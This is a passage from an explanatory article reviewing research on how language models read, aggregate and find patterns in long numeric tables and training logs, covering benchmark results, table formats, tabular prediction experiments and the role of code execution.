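A limit on reply length, rather than a problem with the models' reading, could explain the change with length. At about seven tokens per number, a limit of 2,048 tokens would cut off the copy near the 290th number and leave about 14% of the lists in that range complete. Sun and colleagues mention no such limit in describing the experiment, and they don't say what kinds of errors the models made, so this is only a possibility. A limit would also explain why the Thinking version, which uses tokens for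 reasoning first, did worse, though Sun and colleagues suggest that reasoning acts as noise in a purely mechanical task. Both models are small, and a stronger one, Claude Opus 4.6, has copied one column out of 60 without loss.

### A smaller share of attention for each number

Because attention weights add up to 1, a longer table also leaves less attention for the relevant cell. Suppose the one token that matters scores 5 points higher than all the others, which tie. Among *N* tokens, softmax gives it the weight

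e⁵ / (e⁵ + *N* − 1)

| Tokens | 32 | 512 | 8,192 | 131,072 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of the relevant token | 83% | 23% | 1.8% | 0.1% |

In the example log, 512 tokens would cover only 24 to 34 rows. At that length, more than three quarters of what the model takes in at this step already comes from irrelevant tokens. Sun and colleagues call this attention dispersion and consider it the main reason models fail on long lists. The assumption of tied scores is more plausible for a column of accuracies than for prose, because the cells look alike.

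The problem can be less severe than in this calculation, because the lead a token needs to keep its weight grows only with the logarithm of the length. To keep 83% of the weight, a token's lead would have to rise from 5 points among 32 tokens to 7.8 among 512 and 13.3 among 131,072. A model can learn to produce larger leads, and it can narrow the search over many layers.

That may be enough for a lookup, but a sum depends equally on every value. Even if the model gave no weight to anything else, each of 512 values would get 1/512 of the total weight, which is probably too little to recover the exact digits. The model therefore has to work through the list in parts.

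### Line breaks in long lists

Sun and colleagues propose a remedy called SepSeq, which replaces the space or comma after every 16th number with a line break, so the text doesn't get longer. They tested it on ten tasks with 200 questions each. Six of the tasks used made-up lists of 2 to 512 numbers. The scores below are averages over nine models.

| Task | Ordinary list | With line breaks |
|---|---|---|
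| Count the 1s in a list of 0s and 1s | 42.7% | 76.7% |
| Find the position of the last 1 | 38.8% | 86.6% |
| Find the position of the largest whole number | 75.3% | 92.4% |
| Find the position of the largest decimal | 63.9% | 81.0% |
| Answer questions about stock prices | 13.2% | 27.4% |
| Answer questions about the weather | 26.7% | 44.6% |
| All ten tasks | 51.6% | 69.9% |

Accuracy on the made-up lists dropped steeply with length when the lists had no line breaks, but changed little when they did. All nine models did better with line breaks. GPT-4.1 rose from 61.0% to 82.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 58.9% to 79.1%, but DeepSeek-V3 rose only from 45.7% to 50.9%. Asking the models to think step by step lowered the average to 49.0%. In a separate comparison of Qwen3 models, the smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, did worse with line breaks, and the benefit began at 4 billion. Newer models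 have since replaced all nine and may gain less from line breaks.

The explanation for the gain is less well supported than the gain itself. Sun and colleagues present a theorem that when a model processes a number after a line break, it gives less attention to the numbers before the break. The proof assumes that a line break attracts more attention than an ordinary space or comma. That extra attention means a larger term in the softmax denominator, which shrinks the weights of the earlier numbers. The assumption held in the one model they checked, on ten lists of 20 single-digit numbers.

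But a larger denominator shrinks the weights of all the other tokens in the same proportion, including those of the nearby numbers that the model needs. The proof therefore shows only that the line breaks take attention from both near and distant numbers, not that attention moves from distant numbers to near ones.

Line breaks may also help by making it easier to count. Five of the six tasks with made-up lists ask for a position and the sixth asks for a count, and a model can find a position faster if every line holds 16 numbers. Easier counting can't fully explain the improvement either, because another set of questions about number lists, which also includes questions about positions, barely improved (36.3% to 36.7%).

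A training log in CSV already has a line break after every row, so a researcher can gain more from this method when a long series sits on a single line, such as an array of 500 losses.

### Finding a cell by its label or by its position

A model can often avoid counting in a table because the rows and columns have names. In *NEEDLEINATABLE*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) measured how much this helps. They collected 750 tables, mostly small (80% had at most 40 rows), and asked models for the contents of single cells in two ways. Some questions describe the cell, as in "What was the loss of run B with seed 2?", while others give only its coordinates, as in "What is in the 4th row and 4th column?"

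| Model | Cell described by its labels | Cell given by row and column number |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 81.0% | 65.9% |
| GPT-4o | 68.3% | 26.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 65.7% | 6.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 49.7% | 35.4% |

When a question describes the cell, the model can match its words to a row label and a column header and find the cell where they meet. Coordinates contain no words to match, so the model has to count separators. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B write out their reasoning, which lets them count, and they lose much less accuracy on coordinates than the other two models. Giving GPT-4o the table as an image did not help. It scored 68.3% on descriptions and 18.4% on coordinates.

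Wang and colleagues also cut tables to fixed sizes, from 8 by 8 to 32 by 32 cells, and asked models to retrieve cells by their coordinates. Accuracy fell as the tables grew. The models, including GPT-4o, did best in the first and last rows and worst in the middle. Earlier research had found that models also tend to miss facts in the middle of long prose documents.

The scores for described cells are strangely low for such small tables. GPT-4o wrote these questions, and the researchers kept only those that it then answered correctly by majority vote over several attempts, yet it got almost a third of them wrong in the test. A single reply may be less reliable than a majority vote, or the automatic grading may have rejected some correct answers because of their form. The models are also all from early 2025 or before. The difference between the two kinds of question is therefore better evidence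 than either score alone. That difference gives researchers a reason to label each row of a log uniquely and use the label in their questions.

Wang and colleagues argue that training on such questions improves a model's work with tables in general. After they trained two small models on 12,000 examples, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved from 48.4% to 65.4% on four other table benchmarks. However, its accuracy on described cells rose by less than one point and its accuracy on coordinates only from 6.2% to 8.4%, so better reading of cells can hardly explain the 17-point gain. The training examples also contained detailed reasoning written by GPT-4o, which seems a likelier cause.

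*Probing How Scalable Table Data Enhances General Long-Context Reasoning* reports that training on synthetic tables raised models' scores on several benchmarks with long inputs by about 8% on average.

### From lookup to aggregation

Aggregation also requires choosing the right cells and calculating with them. *Exposing Numeracy Gaps* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used three kinds of question, each with eight possible answers, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. On lists of numbers that averaged about 3,700 tokens, GPT-4o scored 41.7% on retrieval, 30.6% on comparison and 11.6% on summary, which is no better than guessing. Three undergraduates answered all of these questions correctly.

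The labels don't fully describe what the questions require, however. One of the retrieval questions asked for the position of the first −3095 in the list, which requires counting. One of the summary questions asked for the average position of the 30 largest numbers, which hardly any scientist will need. On weather records, the order of the scores even reversed, and GPT-4o scored 15.4% on retrieval and 64.2% on comparison. Retrieval there included finding the first date on which the dew point fell below 9.15 °C, so the model had to check the days one by one.

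Li and colleagues tested no reasoning models, partly because of the cost, so their scores are a poor guide to how current models perform. Most of the models they tested became less accurate when they added two, four or six irrelevant columns, and this finding may have held up better than the scores. Removing unneeded columns from a log before asking about it is an easy precaution.

*FinSheet-Bench* (Ravnik, Ličen and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent figures. It tested ten model configurations on 24 spreadsheets made in the style of private equity funds, each listing between 22 and 152 companies. The models received the spreadsheets as comma-separated text and answered one question at a time without running code. One of the ten, GPT-3.5-Turbo from January 2024, could not fit six of the files into its context window, so the best three are a better guide than all ten together. Those three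 were Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 with reasoning and Claude Opus 4.6 with thinking.

| Operation | All ten configurations | Best three |
|---|---|---|
| Simple lookup | 89.1% | 93.6% |
| Filtering | 70.9% | 84.1% |
| Aggregation, such as a mean for each fund | 53.7% | 76.2% |
| Counting | 41.7% | 66.7% |
| Sorting | 37.5% | 79.2% |
| Complex aggregation | 19.6% | 33.3% |

The bottom row is based on a single question, about the median ratio of debt to earnings for all the funds. To answer it, a model has to collect the values for each fund, put them in order and find the middle. The best three configurations got about 23 of 69 attempts right.

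The models had more trouble telling where one fund ended and the next began than reading individual cells. When asked what one company had been worth at the time of purchase, four of the five best configurations were right every time. But even the top models answered "How many funds are there?" correctly only 83% of the time.

A table's layout can greatly affect accuracy. Average accuracy was 55.2% on one version of a file and 86.2% on another. Both versions listed about 59 companies and gave each fund's name in a row above its companies instead of in a column. The second version also had averages under each fund, so a model could look up some answers that it would otherwise have had to calculate.

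Size also mattered, with average accuracy falling to 48.6% on the largest file, which had 152 companies. On that file, GPT-5.2 with reasoning and Claude Opus 4.6 with thinking each scored 55%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 82%. Each file had only 22 questions, so these scores represent 12 and 18 right answers, and it would be rash to conclude from them that Gemini handles large tables and the other two don't. Results can also be poor on small tables, as the average was 56.8% on a file with only 34 companies.

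Reasoning raised GPT-5.2's overall score from 57.7% to 80.4% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 66.7% to 80.2%. With reasoning, GPT-5.2 wrote about eleven times as many tokens per question.

Even these scores are generous for scientific work, because Ravnik and colleagues accepted numerical answers within 5% of the correct value. The accuracies in the example log differ by less than that, so under the same rule a model could report any one of them in place of another and still be marked correct.

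Because the best models are very good at single lookups, a user could ask for each cell separately and have a program do the calculation. Ravnik and colleagues estimate that this would take about 1,500 requests and cost roughly $100 for a spreadsheet with 100 companies and 15 columns.

### Tables of up to 128,000 tokens

None of the tables so far comes close to filling a modern context window, but two benchmarks use longer ones. *LongTableBench* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2025) tested 52 models on 850 questions about tables of up to 128,000 tokens. It scored them by F1, which combines the share of a model's answers that are correct with the share of the correct answers that the model found.

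*OOLONG* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) used collections of short texts instead of numbers. Each entry has a date, a user and a text, such as a phone message that may be spam. The model must categorize every text and then answer questions about the whole collection, such as which category is most common or how many entries a category has. Phone messages average 57 tokens each, so 8,000 tokens hold about 140 messages and 128,000 tokens hold about 2,200.

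| Benchmark | Model | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongTableBench | GPT-4o | 78.6 | 63.3 | 54.9 |
| LongTableBench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75.6 | 58.5 | 47.8 |
| LongTableBench | DeepSeek-R1 | 74.6 | 64.4 | 49.5 |
| LongTableBench | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 34.7 | 22.7 | 19.7 |
| Oolong | Gemini 3 Pro | 90.9 | 81.9 | 62.4 |
| Oolong | GPT-5 | 85.6 | 76.1 | 46.4 |
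| Oolong | Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.4 | 55.7 | 48.0 |

Scores from the two benchmarks are not comparable. LongTableBench selected many of its questions for medium difficulty, based on how three models had done on them, so its scores are a poor guide to performance on ordinary questions. Oolong gives partial credit for counts. An answer that is off by *d* earns 0.75ᵈ points, so if the correct count is 100, an answer of 101 earns 0.75 and an answer of 110 earns about 0.06. Within each row, however, every model does clearly worse at 128,000 tokens than at 8,000, although all of them accept 128,000-token inputs.

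The type of question affected scores in LongTableBench much as it did in smaller tables. GPT-4o scored 79.0 on finding exact matches, 52.4 on filtering by conditions and 50.0 on a group of tasks that includes sorting and aggregation. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, did much better than the related DeepSeek-V3 on filtering (66.2 to 44.5) but no better on that group (42.4 to 43.7). Written reasoning apparently let it check conditions row by row, which was not enough for operations that need many rows at once.

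Oolong uses texts, but most of its difficulty lies in finding the relevant entries and adding them up, which a scientist also needs a model to do with a long log. A model can also miscount by putting a text in the wrong category. Bertsch and colleagues tested how much this mattered by writing the correct category next to each text, which made the task nearly the same as counting entries in a column. The scores of four models rose by only 0.8 to 10.9 points, and the benefit was not consistently larger for longer inputs.

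The newest models in Oolong's October 2026 results are Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Gemma 4 31B, so the leading models of late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, are missing. At 128,000 tokens, Gemini 3 Pro scored 62.4, compared with 25.1 for its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The newest models may well stay accurate on longer inputs, so the scores in the table are out of date as a measure of what is possible. A researcher should still test a new model at the length of the actual log rather than infer its accuracy from a shorter one.

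### When reasoning runs out of room

A reasoning model can work through a table row by row, but it has to write more as the table gets longer. If it writes 20 tokens about each of 10,000 rows, it needs 200,000 tokens before it can answer.

Bertsch and colleagues found that several models reached this limit. With inputs of 256,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro used up its allowance and returned nothing for 64% of the questions, and Gemini 3 Pro did so for 45%. DeepSeek-R1 failed to give an answer in 56% of a sample of its attempts. It tended to label every text before selecting the relevant ones, and in about a quarter of cases its output included discussion of whether the task was possible. More reasoning also helped less as inputs grew. With short inputs, GPT-5-nano did better on its high reasoning setting than on its low one, but there was little difference beyond 64,000 tokens.

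GPT-5.2 often declined to answer. At 256,000 tokens, it attempted only 32% of the questions, while GPT-5 attempted 83%. GPT-5.2 was right more often on the questions it attempted (53% to 45%), but its total score was much lower. A refusal lowers the benchmark score as much as a wrong count does, but it is much better for a scientist, who might publish the wrong count.

A model can also misread a table in its written working. It may understand the table's layout and still quote the wrong value or leave out one it needs. These mistakes, called data referencing errors, occur in models of all sizes from 1.7 to 20 billion parameters, and they can make the reasoning unreliable even when the final answer happens to be right.

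A second model, called a critic, can check a model's written working for misquotations of the table, which it can't do when the model gives only a direct answer. Rejecting the working that a critic flags has raised the accuracy of answers by up to 12%. A critic with only 4 billion parameters detected misquotations with an average F1 of 78%, which is good enough to filter out many bad answers but not to certify that the remaining ones are free of misquotations.

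### Table formats

LongTableBench offers the broadest comparison of table formats, because each of its questions comes with the same data in seven formats. These are some of the average scores:

| Model | Markdown | CSV | HTML | JSON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67.4 | 66.2 | 64.4 | 58.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.1 | 61.3 | 60.7 | 52.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 58.7 | 58.4 | 57.7 | 58.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 26.9 | 28.8 | 24.7 | 22.1 |
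| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 31.9 | 30.6 | 35.3 | 36.9 |

Markdown and CSV worked well for most models, and JSON was often the worst format. Length may be part of the reason, since JSON usually repeats every column name in every row and so uses more tokens for the same data. It cannot be the only reason, because Qwen2.5-7B did best with JSON, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored about the same with all formats. Larger models generally varied less between formats than small ones, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception.

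How much the format matters also depends on the question. In the test by Wang and colleagues, GPT-4o found cells in simple tables from a description about equally well in Markdown (61.5%) and HTML (63.8%). When it had to find a cell by its coordinates, it did clearly worse in HTML (29.7%) than in Markdown (38.5%).

The difference between formats was largest in tables with merged cells and several levels of headers, where DeepSeek-R1 located 72.4% of cells in Markdown but only 9.6% in HTML. In HTML, a single tag can represent a cell that spans several columns, so the fourth tag in a row may not be in the fourth column. Splitting merged cells and repeating their contents in each row would avoid that problem in any format.

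All the models in these two comparisons date from early 2025 or earlier, and two of the five in the table are small, so the comparisons don't establish which format is best for a current model.

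## Can a model find a pattern spread over many columns?

The answers to some questions about a table aren't in any of its cells. Suppose a lab has a table of 200 training runs, with 30 columns of settings and measurements and a last column that records whether each run failed. The lab wants to know whether a new run will fail. A model has to work out from the old runs how the 30 columns relate to failure, then apply that relationship to the new run.

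Machine learning researchers call this task classification. The columns used for the prediction are the features, and the column to predict contains the labels. Simple programs have done this well for decades. Nearest neighbors, for example, finds the old rows most similar to the new one and copies their label. Logistic regression multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and predicts a label from the total.

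A language model can attempt the same thing without a program if the prompt contains the labeled rows followed by the unlabeled ones. This is called in-context learning because the model learns about the table only from the prompt, and its weights don't change.

*Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (Garnelo and Czarnecki, 2026) tested how well Claude Opus 4.6 does this. The model received each training table and its test table as CSV in a single message and had no tools. The column headers were plain numbers, so the model couldn't guess a feature's meaning from its name. Eight classical methods, including versions of the two above, got the same rows. The main results cover 11 datasets with 4 to 60 features and 150 to 690 rows.

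Accuracy alone can mislead here. If 80% of the runs in a log succeeded, a model can be right 80% of the time by always predicting success. Garnelo and Czarnecki therefore rescaled it:

score = (model's accuracy − majority accuracy) / (best classical accuracy − majority accuracy)

Claude averaged 0.42 over the 11 datasets, on a scale where always giving the most common label scores 0 and the best classical method on the original table scores 1.

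### Five possible causes

| Suspected cause | Experiment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The classes overlap | Move one class away from the other in five steps | Claude improved less than any other method |
| CSV hides the columns | Add the answer itself as one more column | Nearly perfect at most table widths |
| The decimals are too long | Round to 1, 4 or 8 places | No change |
| Too many test rows at once | Send the test rows in halves or quarters | Scores of 0.41 and 0.41, against 0.42 |
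| Too many columns | Mix the columns into a different number of columns | Claude's score fell as columns increased |

The experiment with the answer column shows that Claude can read a wide table. It found the one useful column among as many as 60 others and copied the right values from it. The rounding result suggests that tokenization is not the main problem here, although it causes errors in arithmetic.

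Garnelo and Czarnecki separated the two classes in steps, shifting every row of one class by the same amount along the line through the two class centers. By the last step, the classes no longer overlapped along that line and the classical methods succeeded, but Claude got only 40% of the way from the accuracy of always guessing the more common class to full accuracy.

This poor result on an easy problem, too, could reflect difficulty combining columns, because a gap between two classes can be large overall and still small in every column. If 36 columns on the same scale contribute equally to a gap of 6 units, the classes differ by only 1 unit in each column, because √(36 × 1²) = 6. A method that adds up the columns will detect the gap, while one that looks at them separately may miss it.

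### Random projection

Deleting columns would be a poor way to test whether their number matters, because the deleted ones might be the most informative. Garnelo and Czarnecki used random projection instead, which replaces the original columns with random mixtures of them. Suppose a row has two features, 2 and 5. With randomly chosen weights, four new columns might be:

```
0.3 × 2 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.1
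0.8 × 2 + 0.1 × 5 = 2.1
0.5 × 2 + 0.6 × 5 = 4.0
0.2 × 2 + 0.7 × 5 = 3.9
```

Every row gets the same weights. The table now has four columns instead of two but contains the same information, because anyone who knows the weights can recover 2 and 5 from any two new columns. In matrix notation, a table *X* with *D* columns becomes *XR*, where *R* is a *D* × *d* matrix of random numbers and *d* is the new number of columns.

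Random projection can also make a table narrower. Mixing 60 columns into 16 loses some information but roughly preserves the distances between rows, and projecting to more columns preserves them better. A method that can use all the columns should therefore do at least as well when there are more of them.

The eight classical methods found patterns spread over many columns. As Garnelo and Czarnecki raised the number of columns from 1 to each table's original width, the classical methods' scores stayed level or rose by up to 0.012 per column. Claude's score fell by 0.009 per column, or about 0.14 for every 16 columns. From about 16 columns on, Claude did no better than always guessing the majority class on most datasets, although only six of the 11 have that many columns.

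A second test, on 20 artificial datasets, is cleaner. Each dataset consists of points in a plane, so two columns hold all the information. Garnelo and Czarnecki expanded the datasets to as many as 64 columns without losing any of it. The classical methods again held steady or improved, while Claude's score dropped quickly.

Projection does, however, spread information across the columns. In an ordinary log, a few columns often contain most of the useful information, and a model that finds them can ignore the rest. After projection, every column is a mixture of the original ones and may be of little use alone. In one of the 11 main datasets, the last column determines the label in half of the rows, but projection mixes that column into all the others. Claude may well do better on real wide tables than on projected ones. Its average of 0.42 on the original tables suggests this, because if it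 had scored 0 on all six wide tables, it would have needed an average of 0.93 on the five narrow ones.

Claude's difficulty with wider tables could come from the number of columns or from the number of values it has to combine, since wider tables are also longer. Claude could still look up values in the widest tables, but this doesn't rule out length as the cause, because aggregation gets worse with length much sooner than lookup does. A stricter test would keep the number of cells constant by removing training rows as it adds columns. Either cause would be a problem for tables of neural activations, which can have thousands of columns.

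### How the model behaves with two columns and with many

With only two columns, Claude predicts much like a Gaussian process, a method that gives nearby examples the most influence. Garnelo and Czarnecki gave Claude 60 labeled points from each of the 20 artificial datasets, which include spirals, rings and checkerboards, and asked it to label a grid of 400 new points. They did this ten times in different orders and took the most common answer for each point. These answers matched those of the Gaussian process on 91.6% of the grid and those of the single nearest neighbor on 91.0%.

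Qwen3-235B-A22B, the only other language model tested, also came closest to methods based on distance. This fits earlier research, cited in *MachineLearningLM* (2025), suggesting that language models behave like local learners on numeric inputs.

Garnelo and Czarnecki compared Claude's predictions on the 11 main datasets with those of 252 classical classifiers and found no close match. The most similar classifier agreed with Claude on only 64.8% of predictions, and the next 29 were within a percentage point of that, so none stood out.

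They also tested whether Claude might be an ordinary classifier that falls back on the most common label more often as tables get wider. In each classical method, they replaced a prediction by the most common label with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(*ad* + *b*))

where *d* is the number of columns, and chose *a* and *b* to fit Claude's behavior as closely as possible. Agreement rose by at most 0.64 percentage points. They leave open what the model actually does.

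The drop from 91.6% to 64.8% probably exaggerates the change. The first figure uses the majority of ten answers, which removes much of the randomness in Claude's replies, while the second uses individual answers. If a model often labels the same row differently on a second try, no fixed classifier can agree with it closely. It would be useful to compare the 64.8% with how often Claude gives the same row the same label twice.

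### Rules that do not match the predictions

Scientists usually want the rule as well as the prediction. In a separate experiment on the 20 two-column datasets, Garnelo and Czarnecki gave Claude 160 labeled points and asked it to label 40 more, explain its rule in words and write the rule as a formula. They plotted the formula and compared it by eye with the true pattern.

Claude's stated rule matched the data in six of 20 tasks. In four others, its predictions were largely right but the rule was wrong, so Claude is very unlikely to have made them by applying the rule. In the remaining ten, both the predictions and the rule were wrong.

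The predictions failed in half of the tasks, which is odd because Claude otherwise does well with two columns. Asking for an explanation and a fixed output format may have changed how it worked, or the judgment by eye may have been strict. The four tasks with good predictions and a wrong rule are the most worrying for a scientist, because accurate predictions would normally make the rule look trustworthy. A scientist can at least check a formula easily by applying it to rows the model has not seen.

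### Famous datasets

A model can also seem to find a pattern when it has already learned the answers in training. The iris dataset, which gives four measurements for each of 150 flowers from three species, has appeared in textbooks and tutorials for decades, often in full. A language model's training data probably contains many copies of it, including the species labels.

Garnelo and Czarnecki tested whether the model had memorized the datasets. They removed every row of one class from the training table and asked for the labels of exactly those rows. With iris, the prompt might contain only the first two species, while all the test flowers belong to the third. A method that learns only from the prompt can't give a label it has never seen, so it should score 0, as all eight classical methods did. Claude recovered the missing labels almost perfectly for iris and a breast cancer dataset, and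 to a large extent for datasets on wine and banknotes. Garnelo and Czarnecki left all four datasets out of their main results.

Memorization is a likely explanation, but a model could also infer these labels by elimination. If every training row is labeled 0 and the test rows look quite different, 1 is a sensible guess. The classes in these four datasets are easy to tell apart, which would make such a guess easier. The breast cancer data have 30 features, so if Claude was reasoning rather than remembering, the probe may have removed a wide table that Claude could handle.

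Contamination has also affected other research. *The Illusion of Generalization* (Gorla and Puduppully, 2026) re-examined Tabula-8B, a language model trained specifically to make predictions from tables, on 165 datasets. For yes-or-no and categorical labels, the model's median improvement over always guessing the most common label was close to zero. The datasets it did best on were widely contaminated, and some had a complete overlap between training and test data. A good score on a famous dataset therefore gives a researcher little reason to trust a model with a new, unpublished log.

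### How far the result carries

The column experiments tested one language model, Claude, in one setup. The prompt included an instruction to analyze the data before predicting, so Claude could write some working, but a 60-second time limit and a cap of 16,000 output tokens ruled out long reasoning. Reasoning has greatly improved arithmetic and work with spreadsheets, and it might help here too. For example, a model could choose a few promising columns and check them row by row, but this would take many tokens and would help less if the signal is spread thinly over all the columns.

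Garnelo and Czarnecki also have an interest in the outcome. Garnelo works for Fundamental, whose main product is Nexus, a model that makes predictions from tables. The company launched in February 2026 with $255 million in funding, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Garnelo and Czarnecki had already argued in a white paper, *Developing Foundation Models for Real-World Tabular Data*, that ordinary language models are poorly suited to this task. The new experiments don't compare Claude with Nexus or any similar model, so they can't support the recommendation to use one. They do show that Claude performed worse than simple methods that anyone can run for free.

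In *Why are LLMs missing on Tabular Benchmark Leaderboards?*, Çelik and Purucker are more cautious about the general evidence. They write for Prior Labs, a competitor of Fundamental that makes a specialized model called TabPFN. They say that no exhaustive benchmark yet compares language models with specialized ones, and that language models do well when a table has 64 labeled rows or fewer.

The experiments cost less than $1,000 in total for input tokens, so others could easily repeat them. No one seems to have published a repeat of the column experiment on a newer model.

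### Newer models and the role of column names

The closest evidence on newer models comes from *Typed Decision Models on Tabular Data* by Zhang, Ye and Zha (2026). In October 2026, they tested GPT-6 Luna (with reasoning turned off) and Qwen3.8-27B on ten classification datasets. Each prompt included real column names and descriptions and a question about one row. The scores below are macro-F1, which weights every class equally, however rare.

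| Labeled examples in the prompt | GPT-6 Luna | Qwen3.8-27B | TabPFN-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5 | 52.2 | – |
| 4 | 64.9 | 59.2 | 51.5 |
| 16 | 64.5 | 59.5 | 59.5 |
| 64 | 66.2 | 65.4 | 70.8 |
| As many as fit (30 to 681) | 69.3 | 67.1 | 77.8 |

(The row for 64 examples leaves out one dataset with about 100 features, because the examples did not fit.)

The language models start ahead of TabPFN but improve less with more examples. Going from 4 examples to as many as fit raises TabPFN's score by 26 points and GPT-6 Luna's by 4. Much of the language models' initial advantage comes from the column names, because a model can use what it learned about blood pressure in training to make a fair guess about heart disease without finding any pattern in the table. With no examples and no column names, GPT-6 Luna's score fell to 49.4 and Qwen's to 39.7.

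Individual predictions were also unstable. When Zhang and colleagues put the columns in a different order, 20% of Qwen's answers changed, compared with 1% when they sent the same prompt twice. The overall score barely moved (52.2 to 52.5), so a researcher who looks only at accuracy would not notice these changes. Column order has no meaning in such a table, so it would not affect a method that relied on a real pattern.

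*Do You Even Need More Data?* (Grushina, Kuvshinova and colleagues, 2026) found a similar learning curve in five older or smaller models on its benchmark, TabLens (first posted as LLMTabBench). The first 16 examples gave most of the benefit, and one model, GLM-4.7 Flash, got worse between 16 and 64. A version of TabPFN kept improving over the same range.

In TabLens, language models also became less accurate as a dataset's intrinsic dimensionality rose. This differs from the result for Claude because intrinsic dimensionality is the number of independent directions in which the rows vary, not the number of columns. Points from a plane still have an intrinsic dimensionality of 2 after random projection has spread them over 64 columns. TabPFN's accuracy fell too, which suggests that those datasets were simply harder. *TabGemma* (2025) comes closer to supporting Garnelo and Czarnecki, because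 it reports that a Gemma model with extra training on tables handled long inputs less well as the number of rows and columns increased.

### What examples and training can teach

A simpler task is to imitate a table. *Categorical Prior Lock-in* (Pelusi, Braghin and Trombetta, 2026) asked two models with 7 billion parameters to generate new rows like the examples they were shown. It measured the distance between the generated and real distributions on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). With ten examples, Qwen2.5-7B reduced the distance for numeric columns from about 0.5 to 0.2.

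For columns with between 12 and 494 categories, the distance was still at least 0.21 after 100 examples. Some of that distance is unavoidable, since 100 rows are too few to show how common each of 494 categories is. Further training on a tenth of each table reduced the average distance for categories to about a fifth, but it also gave the model far more rows to learn from.

Training on a very large scale can teach a language model to use wide tables. Dou, Jain and colleagues (*VRLLM*, 2026) trained Llama 3.2 1B on billions of Visa payment records with hundreds of features each. At a fixed rate of false alarms, the trained model detected 38.3% of the rare target cases. Visa's existing model detected 37.5%, and the best of the other methods detected 11.8%. Leading language models without this training detected none. The basic design of a language model therefore allows it to combine hundreds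 of columns. But the small model learned the pattern from billions of rows, and a scientist with a new log of 200 runs needs a model that can learn a pattern from the prompt.

The payment records also show that a specialized model can miss most cases. TabPFN-3, given 800,000 examples but no further training, detected only 3.2% of them.

### Trends and rules in a single series

Finding a pattern can be hard even in one column. In *Evaluating LLMs' Ability to Understand Numerical Time Series for Text Generation*, Arai, Ishigaki and colleagues (2025) gave models series of yearly values, such as crime rates, and required them to answer without showing their work. For most calculated answers, the researchers accepted any value within 5% of the correct one. They used F1 to score answers about peaks and dips, since a series can have several.

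| Task | GPT-4o | OpenAI o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Find the largest value | 100% | 100% |
| Fill a gap from the values on either side | 90% | 100% |
| Find all the peaks | 64% | 82% |
| Find all the dips | 52% | 79% |
| Fit a straight line and predict the next value | 26% | 56% |

Scores were lower for fitting a line than for filling a gap, because fitting a line requires all the values and filling a gap requires only two. OpenAI o1 is a reasoning model, which probably explains most of its lead. Both models are old, and the best current ones would very likely do better.

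A scientist also has to think of a rule and test it. In a pilot experiment in late 2024, 11 models tried to discover ten hidden rules about lists of whole numbers, such as "every number is a multiple of 3 or 5, but not of 15". For each rule, a model saw three lists that followed it. The model could then propose five new lists per round, for up to 19 rounds, and learn which of them followed the rule. Nine of the models discovered one rule or none, OpenAI's o1-preview discovered three, and Claude 3.6 Sonnet discovered four.

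Ten rules are too few to rank the models precisely, and models have since improved too much for these scores to describe current ones. The models' errors are more informative. Some models made simple arithmetic mistakes. Apart from replies in the wrong format, the most common problem was that models mainly proposed lists they expected to follow their rule, although the instructions repeatedly told them to try to disprove it. When a list contradicted the rule, some models kept the rule and added an exception.

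## Does letting the model write code remove the errors?

When a model writes a program, the computer that runs it does the reading, counting and adding, which removes most of the errors described so far. But calculating is only one step of an analysis. To find the run with the highest mean accuracy in the example log, a model has to get six steps right:

| Step | In the example log | Does code remove the errors? |
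|---|---|---|
| Locate the data | Open the current log, not an older copy | No |
| Interpret the columns | Treat "accuracy" as accuracy on test questions | No |
| Choose the computation | Average each run's seeds instead of taking the maximum | No |
| Run it | Calculate four means | Yes |
| Read the output | Copy "C" and 0.873 into the reply | Mostly |
| State the conclusion | Report that C leads A by 0.0035, while B's two seeds differ by 0.037 | No |

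Code helps somewhat with the other steps. The model can print the column names or list the values in a column before it decides what to calculate. It also gets an error message when a program crashes, but not when the program averages the wrong column.

### Retyping the numbers or opening the file

Writing code doesn't seem to prevent copying errors if the model has to type the data into its program. If a user pastes 500 losses into a chat and asks for the mean, the model may write a program that begins with a list of all 500, and it has to predict every digit of that list token by token. One small model copied only 14% of lists of about this length perfectly. *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (2026) argues that making models larger won't by itself fix the problem, because neither their training nor the way they generate text guarantees an exact copy of a long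 sequence. Training models to be helpful and concise may make copying worse, since it rewards them for summarizing long, repetitive data.

The objection holds only for programs that contain the data. If the losses are in a file, the program can open it:

```
import pandas as pd
df = pd.read_csv("log.csv")
print(df["loss"].mean())
```

Here the model types a file name and a column name but none of the losses, so it can't drop or alter any of them. It copies only the result, so its chance of a copying mistake no longer grows with the number of rows.

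The model can still skip the tool or miscopy its output, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did in the addition tests by Bie and colleagues. Those sums had up to 101 digits, so miscopying should be much rarer when the output is a mean loss with only three or four digits. A user can catch both mistakes by asking for the program and its printed output along with the answer.

The program may also misread a file's format when opening it. If a column of step counts contains the values 900 and "1,000", pandas, the Python library in the example, reads the column as text by default because of the comma. Text sorts alphabetically, so the program would report 900 as the largest step count.

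### Filters, formats and double counting

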